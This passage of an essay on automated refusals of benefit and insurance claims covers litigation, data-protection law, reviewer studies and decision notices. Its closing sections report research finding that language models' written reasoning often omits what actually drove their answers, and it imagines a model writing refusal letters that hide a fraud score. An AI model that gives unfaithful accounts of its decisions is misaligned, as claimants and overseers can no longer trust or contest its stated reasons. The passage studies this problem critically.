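The ruling also narrowed the case. Drozd dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the PxDx claims, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters, and the plaintiffs had no contrary evidence. Patients evidently find it hard to know whether a person or a program refused their claims.

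By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two plaintiffs remained, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties agreed, subject to the judge's approval, that the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### The European test

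American plan documents can promise a human decision-maker, but in Europe the question arises under data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, subject to safeguards. An organisation can easily try to avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process and arguing that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

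In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not be treated as having decided anything.

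The same reasoning should cover a vendor's fraud score that a benefits office nearly always follows. The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. But an office could agree with a score that often after reading every file, because the score was accurate. The *SCHUFA* test is how much the outcome depends on the score, which is separate from how carefully somebody reviewed it.

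### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Britain's version of the article as Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

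For the intelligence services, the same Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". Cigna's refusals would not count as entirely automated under this looser test, however quickly its medical directors reviewed them, because each director could have rejected a refusal. The word "meaningful" in Article 22A ought to require more than the opportunity to intervene.

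The British data protection regulator, the ICO, follows the new definition in its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the regulator consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. LOTI's report on British public services, *Humans in the lead* (2026), describes a proper review as timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

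The weakness of the British scheme is that an organisation escapes the safeguards by claiming that its reviewer is meaningfully involved. Claimants can't see the reviewer at work, so they are badly placed to disagree. The regulator found a similar problem in recruitment. Many employers described their tools as decision support, but according to Inside Privacy, the evidence suggested that in practice the tools often made the decisions without meaningful human involvement. In a draft assessment of its guidance, ICO (2026) also reported that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

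### The duty to inquire

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that English common law requires officials who rely on AI to find out whether their reliance is justified. The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s, when the education secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. The council wanted to keep them, but teachers had threatened not to help select pupils, and the secretary doubted that the council could finish the selection in time. Lord Diplock thought the secretary had not adequately informed himself, because he had never established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

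Suppose a benefits officer suspends a payment because a model flagged the claim. If the officer believes such flags are right 90% of the time, when they are right 15% of the time, as in the earlier example, he can't weigh the flag sensibly however long he studies it. Expecting each officer to test the model would be unrealistic, but the department could test it once and tell its staff the result.

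This duty applies whether or not a person's involvement counts as meaningful under Article 22A, so it covers many cases that the statutory safeguards miss. But it is not very demanding. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries made were sufficient. A department that had a plausible report from the model's vendor might well meet that standard.

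The legal scholar Paul Craig would ask more of officials where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review more closely where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can accommodate this, since information about a system's reliability matters more as the authority relies more on the system. Craig's approach seems better for claimants because they would not have to show that the authority had been irrational. However, it would also draw judges further into technical disputes, and Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, considers judicial review in its current form only partly suited to scrutinising automated decisions.

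### State laws on refusing health care

American states have mostly dealt with the problem one industry at a time, starting with health insurance. Their rules look similar but would affect a system like PxDx quite differently.

| State | Rule for refusals based on medical necessity | Effect on batch sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120, since January 2025) | Software may not refuse care; a licensed clinician must decide, considering the patient's own circumstances | Forbids it if nobody considers the individual patient |
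| Arizona (HB 2175, since July 2026) | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation | Forbids it |
| Texas (SB 815, since September 2025) | An automated decision system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Probably forbids it, and perhaps slower reviews that lean on the software |
| Nebraska (LB 77, since January 2026) | An algorithm based on AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal | May allow it |

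Nebraska's rule is the weakest for two reasons. An insurer could say that the doctor's signature gave the refusal a second basis, and a list of matching codes may not count as AI. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is one by any ordinary definition, since it follows fixed steps to sort claims, but the denial shows the risk of a law that depends on the type of technology. Arizona avoids this argument by regulating what the doctor does.

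The Texas rule has the opposite problem. It is unclear whether a program has partly made a refusal when a doctor reads the whole file and agrees with the program's suggestion. A strict reading would push insurers to hide the suggestion until the doctor has decided, or to use such programs only for approvals. A loose reading would let the doctor follow the suggestion every time.

Federal law limits the reach of these statutes. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employer-provided benefits, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that this exception saves California's older rule requiring a clinician to decide, because the rule prevents insurers from selling cheaper cover under which software decides, and probably leads them to pay more claims. However, many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer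 only for administration. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to those plans, which cover most Americans with health cover through work. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rule on physician review.

An executive order of December 2025 also instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't override a state statute by itself, and a rule like Arizona's would be hard to challenge as an AI law because it regulates doctors' reviews regardless of what software the insurer uses.

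### What experiments have found about reviewers

All these rules assume that a person who reviews a case properly will catch the software's mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. The systems in these experiments are now old, and few of the tasks resembled a benefits claim.

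A more recent experiment, *LLMs in Social Services* (2026), comes much closer. Jennah Gosciak and colleagues gave difficult questions about SNAP food assistance to caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Those without help answered 49% correctly. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. The most accurate suggestions raised the score by 27 percentage points, but caseworkers were still wrong about a quarter of the time because they didn't always accept correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds by misleading caseworkers who would otherwise have known the answer.

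People may defer to advice from humans as much as to advice from machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received advice, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, including the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials warier than usual. If an insurer replaced its software with a junior employee's recommendations, its reviewers might therefore defer to them about as much.

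A study of real decisions is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard what the caller alleged and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that didn't fit. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, saw little beyond the codes the software had already compared. Giving a reviewer information the software lacks is probably more useful than telling her to be vigilant.

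Writing down a provisional view before seeing the recommendation may also help, because it gives the reviewer something to compare the recommendation with. Florida legislators proposed a version of this in HB 527, a bill for the 2026 session that would require the reviewer to analyse the facts independently of any AI before denying an insurance claim.

### How to tell whether a review is real

A regulator can't watch every reviewer, so it has to rely on indirect signs. The most obvious is the time spent on each case. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for reading a medical file, but a longer average doesn't show that anyone read one. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 refusals in two seconds each and spends just under ten minutes on each of ten others. Her average is one minute, although 90 people got no review. An auditor should therefore look at the whole spread of times. The type of case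 also matters, because five seconds is enough to see that a procedure code is missing. Times become less reliable once staff know they are being timed, since they can leave a file open without reading it.

A log showing that a reviewer opened no files is harder to explain away, but a reviewer can also open a file without reasoning about it. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for bone pain, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PxDx to deny the claim. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted the records, upheld the denial because they did not show a previously documented deficiency. That reason made no sense, because the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer later decided in van Terheyden's favour.

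The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is more tempting because it seems to measure independence. If reviewers reject nothing in 100,000 cases, something is wrong with the review or the software is astonishingly good. Low rates above zero say much less. Compare two insurers:

- At the first, 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors.
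- At the second, 20% are wrong and reviewers catch one in twenty.

Suppose two insurers each have an override rate of 1%, and their reviewers reject only wrong recommendations. If the first insurer's system is wrong in 2% of cases and the second's in 20%, then 1% of the first insurer's claimants and 19% of the second's still get a wrong decision. A target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

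A reviewer's written notes help show that she made a real decision if they mention facts about the individual that did not come from the software. A sentence such as "I have considered all the evidence and agree" could go in any file. Even a detailed note is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can draft one from the recommendation in seconds. An auditor would need to ask the reviewer about some of the cases, or check when she wrote the note and what she had looked at by then.

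None of these measures covers reviewers' authority or incentives. Australia's aged-care delegates could not change a classification, however long they studied the assessment. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Counting cases this way gives doctors a reason to sign quickly, whatever the manual requires.

The best check is probably to test reviewers with cases whose answers the organisation already knows. It could take old claims that experts have settled, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them, and mix them all into the queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of weapons. The reviewers' results on these cases measure how many errors they catch, which the override rate cannot do. The method takes staff time and the test cases need to look real, but the effort would be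 small for an insurer that handles millions of claims. The organisation can also use the results to find out whether the reviewers do more good than harm.

### When review makes decisions less accurate

If reviewers sometimes reject correct recommendations, they can introduce more errors than they remove. Let e be the share of the software's proposed refusals that are wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and w the chance that she overturns a correct one. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

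e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and overturn 4% of the correct ones, they remove 100 errors and add 32, so errors fall from 200 to 132. If better software gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewers remove 25 errors and add 38, so errors rise from 50 to 63. The objection that reviewers can add more errors than they remove therefore gets stronger as software improves. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

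But the errors in the second case are of different kinds. Without review, 50 people wrongly lose their claims. With review, only 25 do, but 38 people receive money they weren't entitled to. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The two harms may be close for a $350 blood test, but the wrongful refusal is surely much worse when the benefit pays someone's rent, as Justice Brennan argued about the Eldridges' home.

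The case for review is weakest when the criteria are precise, the facts are undisputed and tests show that reviewers add mistakes. Requiring a reviewer's signature on every such refusal wastes money and may mislead claimants into thinking that someone considered their claims. Review is much more valuable where the law calls for judgment or the file contains something the software can't use. If an agency finds its reviewers inaccurate, it should check whether they had enough time and information before concluding that they are unnecessary.

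### Automating approvals only

Under the compromise suggested earlier for welfare offices, software may approve claims but only people may refuse them. Reviewers would then have much more time for each possible refusal. Suppose an office has 500 staff hours for 10,000 claims. If staff review everything, they have three minutes per claim, but if software approves 8,000, they have fifteen minutes for each of the other 2,000.

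PxDx already does half of this, since it approves claims with matching codes. A doctor would have to read the file for each remaining claim. Because each review would cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would probably go back to paying for most of the nerve tests and lose most of the $2.4 million a year. Muney would object that unnecessary tests raise premiums for everyone and can harm patients. This concern is reasonable, but an insurer can discourage such tests in other ways. It could tell doctors in advance which diagnoses qualify, or review a sample of claims and focus on doctors who often order the test without good reason.

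Fraud is a more serious problem. Once people learn what the software approves, some will shape their claims to fit, and a doctor can pick a diagnosis code that matches. The organisation therefore has to check some approved claims afterwards, chosen partly at random. If it finds an honest mistake, it should be slow to ask for the money back. Otherwise a claimant can get a quick approval and then, two years later, a debt for money she has already spent.

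"Approval" also needs a strict definition. When software offers Helen Brandt $2,100 for a floor that will cost $6,000 to repair, it has approved a payment and refused the other $3,900. A person should have to decide any award below what the claimant asked for, and any claim the software leaves in a queue for months, since delay is an adverse decision too.

Even with these precautions, reviewers will know that the software did not approve the claims they review. They may treat that as a recommendation to refuse, and the experiments with caseworkers suggest that some would follow it even when it conflicted with what they knew. An office could reduce this risk by mixing in claims that the software would have approved, without telling reviewers which they are. Those claimants would wait a little longer, but if reviewers refused many of them, the office would learn that its staff were treating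 a claim's presence in the queue as a reason to refuse it.

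## Notice and reasons

An agency or insurer that refuses a claim has to tell the claimant. The notice tells her what the agency or insurer has decided or intends to do, and the statement of reasons gives the facts, rules and reasoning behind that decision or proposal. Both usually come in one letter.

A woman who is told only that she lost a benefit because her income is too high can't tell whether the office made a mistake. If she is told that the office counted $900 a month from a job she left in March, she can see the error, knows that an appeal is worth making and can look for her resignation letter. Specific reasons also spare people hopeless appeals. A decision-maker who has to name the rule and the evidence may also discover that one of them is missing.

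*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) draws its recommendations from a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers on automated government decisions. It argues that a notice should let people, and anyone helping them, understand how the agency reached the decision and what they must present to contest it. It would also require agencies to disclose that an automated process played a part.

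### What the letter must contain

American law specifies in some detail what a notice must contain. The table compares federal rules for Medicaid, federal rules for employer health plans under ERISA, and California's rules for insurance claims, which are among the more detailed state rules.

| | Medicaid | Employer health plan | Insurance claim in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A clear statement of the specific reasons | The specific reasons, in language the member can understand | Every ground for refusal, with its factual and legal basis |
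| Rule | The regulation or change in law behind the action | The plan provision, and any internal guideline used or an offer of a free copy | The policy provision or exclusion, and how it applies |
| Missing evidence | No general requirement | What else the member could send, and why the plan needs it | No general requirement |
| Challenge | The right to a hearing, and when benefits continue meanwhile | The appeal procedure, its deadlines and the right to sue | The right to ask the state insurance department for a review |

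A Medicaid agency must also state when the change takes effect and normally send the notice at least ten days before that date. In Britain, claimants can get a written explanation of any benefits decision they have a right to appeal, as Counsel notes.

None of these three American lists expressly requires the writer to mention software. An algorithm is arguably an "internal guideline" under the ERISA rules, but a member who doesn't know a plan used one is unlikely to ask for it.

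### Idaho's care budgets

In 2013, about 3,300 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho received care through Medicaid at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs, and a program called the budget tool converted the answers into a dollar limit on that person's care. It adjusted a fixed sum for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other answers.

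In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed its formula for participants' budgets. It cut the starting sum from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, changed the weights and stopped counting a need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn. In its letters, the department gave the new figure and explained only that it came from an inventory of the person's needs and a review of the file. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the department claimed the reasons were "trade secrets".

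In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that restored the old budgets until the department gave proper notice. The department had argued that nobody had lost anything yet, because a budget was only the first step towards a plan of services and an appeal could increase it. The judges replied that the budget capped the services in practice. They also thought it illogical to deny people reasons because they could have a hearing, when they needed those reasons to prepare for the hearing. The Constitution required the notice to contain enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense".

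In 2012 the department proposed a notice with the full calculation and needs inventory attached, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The notice gave a participant all of that year's numbers, but from those alone she couldn't tell whether the assessor thought her needs had fallen or the department had changed the formula. She needed to know which had happened because she would dispute the assessment with medical evidence but a new formula with a legal challenge.

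Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected a second draft for the same reason. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, he considered a third, which had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. An assessor could tick the box because a care worker had told her that a man could now dress himself. She would not have to write anything more, so the man would not know whose account to dispute. Winmill suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a space to explain the verification.

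#### Errors that no letter would show

The participants' lawyers also obtained the records behind the tool. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the department abolished reconsideration of budgets, staff had raised 62% of those they reconsidered. A participant could not have learned any of this from her own letter, however clear it was.

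Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. He ordered the department to produce four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly;
- to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that staff applied when someone asked for a larger budget;
- to let participants use the scored assessment booklet at appeal hearings;
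- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

The last of these was necessary because a notice helps only people who can use it. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

Participants could look at their answers in the booklet but could not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher feared lost sales and coaching. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the publisher's interest in secrecy. Assessors copied scores between pages by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He noted that the department could limit the harm to the publisher by releasing only the relevant pages under a protective order.

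The same problem later disrupted the settlement. The department agreed to build a new tool and chose another commercial assessment, but its publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that an unconditional ban on their seeing it, even during appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, so the department had to start again.

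In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Judge Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline by almost three years. He accepted that it had made serious efforts, but not that it had taken every reasonable step. He ordered it to pay the opposing lawyers' monitoring fees for a year. As of November 2025, the state still had no new system. Until it does, participants can keep their older budgets if those are higher.

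The department was right that it would lose the tool if it disclosed the manual. But before choosing the assessment, it could have settled who would be allowed to read the manual. Landau and colleagues recommend that when agencies buy software, they address people's ability to contest decisions, and Idaho's experience is a strong argument for doing so.

### Arkansas's care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person needed. The state then introduced an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by their needs and allots hours accordingly. Almost half the people in the programme lost services. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that assessments cut Ethel Jacobs from 46 hours a week to 35 and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral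 palsy, from 56 to 32. Both appealed, which put the cuts on hold.

Jacobs, who was 90, sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D.P. Marshall Jr. found the notice inadequate but rejected her argument that the state had no ascertainable standards, so the state could keep the algorithm if it explained the results. He ordered the state to write the notice in plain terms, refer to the method when explaining why it was reducing her benefits, and be as specific as reasonably practicable about her health conditions and the care she was losing. The state later revised its notices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*.

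Ledgerwood and six others argued instead in state court that the state had not properly told the public about the algorithm when it adopted the rule. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and in 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the state from using the algorithm to allot hours to anyone until it adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account.

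Jacobs won a better explanation, while Ledgerwood's group stopped the algorithm across the state. But a state can fix a defect in public notice. Arkansas adopted a new rule, the trial judge lifted the ban, and the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because nothing was left to decide.

The litigation also revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly reduced people's hours. If a nurse had made that mistake, the patient's family could have asked her about it. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan researcher who helped develop the method, still defends using algorithms to allocate care on the basis of studies. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he criticises Arkansas for moving people abruptly to a new system without properly explaining why, and suggests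 giving staff some room to adjust its results.

Arkansas replaced the algorithm with another assessment in January 2019, and new complaints followed. In the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), three people said the state had cut or ended their care while their appeals were pending. One of them, Jacquelyn Dearmore, also said her notice did not properly explain the cut. The state conceded the interruptions but called them mistakes. Officials can usually avoid personal liability for damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and the court held that the right to adequate notice of a benefit cut was clearly established. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

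### Medicaid notices in other states

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, uses an automated system to decide who is eligible. In August 2024, after a trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that the programme had violated the Medicaid Act, due process and disability law. He wrote that getting coverage should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". People who still qualified had lost coverage, partly because the system had loaded the wrong data or placed them in the wrong household.

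A person can qualify for Medicaid under several categories, such as low income or disability. If the software checks only one category, a letter may accurately explain why she doesn't qualify under it and still mislead her about whether she qualifies for Medicaid. An adequate notice would therefore list the categories the agency considered.

Florida families who had lost Medicaid brought a class action, *Chianne D. v. Weida*, in 2023. They alleged that computer-generated notices gave stock reasons, such as income above the limit, without the income figure the state had used. A parent who reads only that her income is too high cannot tell whether the state counted a former partner's wages or left a child out of the household.

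A person with a strong complaint about a notice may struggle to have it heard in federal court. Gillian Filyaw lost her Medicaid coverage in Nebraska in 2024 and argued that the notice violated due process. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit held that state immunity barred her suit because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The same court had let the Arkansas suit proceed because the state reassessed people every year by the same methods. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question allow suits to restore benefits that a state is unlawfully withholding. Their view seems better, since a person who lost coverage still lacks it, no matter when the state sent the notice.

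### The European right to an explanation

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. She asked how it had reached that assessment, relying on a GDPR provision that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

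The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she might not understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might explain that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

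Telling an applicant what change would have altered the decision, such as a different address, is useful if she wants to reapply or spots that the company has her address wrong. It is less useful if she thinks the company shouldn't consider her address at all. Many other changes might also have altered the result, and a company could pick the least embarrassing one. An explanation should therefore include the factors that counted most against her as well as an example of what would have helped.

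The company argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a business making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. A country may not adopt a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The scoring company in the earlier *SCHUFA* case had also kept its weights secret, and this ruling limits how far a business can use secrecy to avoid giving an explanation.

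Some countries require more disclosure when the decision-maker is a public authority. According to Ferrari Zumbini, French courts do not let authorities rely on trade secrets when an algorithm affects individual rights. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of a program that determines who qualifies for a subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini also warns that complete disclosure can overwhelm people with technical information. Organisations like Civio can use source code to look for faults that affect many claimants, but an individual also needs a short explanation of her own case.

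Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if:

- the organisation based the decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

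The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and systems for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover home insurance claims, so Helen Brandt would have to rely on other rules. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86, which provides a right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so postponing them wouldn't by itself delay the right. But the same chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that the right covers no systems until those rules apply.

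### Two letters for one refusal

Brandt's insurer might have refused her claim like this:

> Dear Ms Brandt,
>
> Thank you for your recent claim. We have carefully reviewed all available information using our advanced claims technology. Unfortunately, your policy does not cover this loss. If you have any questions, please contact our customer service team.

For a better letter, suppose that the insurer had first sent a plumber and that a senior claims handler had read her report:

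> Dear Ms Brandt, we have refused your claim of 4 March for $6,000 to repair your kitchen floor. Exclusion 7 of your policy rules out damage from a leak that lasted more than fourteen days. We think yours lasted about eight weeks. Our plumber inspected the pipe on 11 March and found heavy corrosion at the joint and mould behind the wall. We enclose her report and photographs. Our software had also suggested an old leak because of the age of your house, but we did not rely on that. Maria Ortega, a senior claims handler, made this decision. If you think the leak was shorter, you can send us anything that shows when it began, such as water bills or another plumber's report. We will send you a free copy of your file if you ask. You can appeal by 17 May, by letter or by telephone. Someone who took no part in this decision will consider your appeal. You can also complain to the state insurance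 department, whose details are below.

| What the second letter adds | What Brandt can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exclusion and its fourteen-day limit | Check the policy and see that the length of the leak decides the claim |
| The plumber's findings and report | Ask another plumber whether corrosion and mould prove an eight-week leak |
| The software's role and the name of the decision-maker | Check whether the handler had authority and relied on anything besides the age of the house |
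| Examples of useful evidence | Send water bills instead of more photographs of the floor |
| The deadline and routes of appeal | Appeal in time and to the right place |

The first letter would fit any refused claim. The insurer could not truthfully have written the second without inspecting the pipe, so a duty to give specific reasons also puts pressure on it to investigate. If an agency renews a benefit every year, the letter would also need to explain what had changed since last year, as in Idaho.

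Letters that give specific reasons take longer to write, and an insurer with thousands of refusals a week will want to automate them. Filling in a template from the handler's recorded findings is fairly safe. A language model can write a much more fluent letter from the same file, but it can also write one when nobody has made any findings. MiDAS sent standard questionnaires that led people into admitting fraud, whereas a language model could tailor a misleading letter to each recipient.

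### Whether a model's reasons are the real reasons

If an insurer refuses a claim and then asks a language model to write the reasons, the model has to guess them unless the file records them. It can write a convincing letter for a wrong refusal as easily as for a right one. Having the model decide the claim doesn't necessarily solve this, because its account of how it decided may be wrong.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. By analogy, a model might refuse a claim because of a high fraud score in the file, then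 write a letter that discusses only a policy exclusion.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues changed details in questions to see which ones affected language models' answers, then compared the results with the models' explanations. On questions about social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had mattered. Both findings are worrying for benefits and insurance, where a decision letter might cite a missing document when the claimant's nationality had changed the outcome.

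Models can also justify contradictory answers. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether B came out before A. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04%. Today's models are stronger than the best of 2025, but even a perfectly consistent model may not be candid, since it could always follow the fraud score and never mention it.

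There is some evidence that models can describe their own decisions. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using hidden weights for each feature. The model could then report those weights with moderate accuracy, and further training improved its reports, including for choices it had not practised explaining. It may therefore be possible to train models to give better reasons, but an agency would still need to test this on its own decisions.

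#### Reasons invented afterwards

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a US court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when making it. In employer health plan cases, some courts similarly refuse to consider a ground for denial that the plan first raises in court, because the member had no chance to answer it during the plan's internal appeal.

This rule stops an agency from defending a refusal with an explanation that a model writes months later, but it doesn't exclude a false explanation that the model writes at the time of the decision, since that reason is on the record from the start. Courts can reject a contrived reason, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it found that the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census didn't match the evidence. But courts normally presume that officials are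 honest and, since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), have rarely let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision.

One could reply that people don't know their own reasons very well either. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. The law tolerates this in human officials, and mostly requires that the stated reasons be lawful, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the result. On that view, it shouldn't matter how a model reached a refusal if the letter gives a good reason for it.

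This is a fair answer when the stated reason settles the claim. If Brandt's leak lasted eight weeks, the exclusion applies whatever factors led to the model's decision. The answer works less well when the decision involves judgment, or when the claimant can disprove the reason. Suppose Brandt uses her appeal to prove that the leak lasted three days, but the model refuses the claim again on a new ground because the fraud score is still in the file. She has then wasted her appeal disputing a reason that did not affect the outcome.

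Because software can be rerun, an auditor could take Brandt's file, change the leak from eight weeks to three days, and leave everything else alone. The auditor would run each version 100 times, because a language model's answers vary. If the model refuses the claim 96 times with the long leak and 5 times with the short one, the length of the leak clearly matters. If it refuses 94 times with the short leak, something else is probably causing the refusals. That may be a second valid ground, which the letter should then have included. The auditor could next remove the fraud score and see whether the refusals stop.

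This test requires the insurer to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the file. Landau and colleagues go further and recommend that the same inputs produce the same output whenever someone challenges a decision. That is easy for a rule-based system but harder for an AI agent, which may look up records that have since changed or send messages that differ from its actions.

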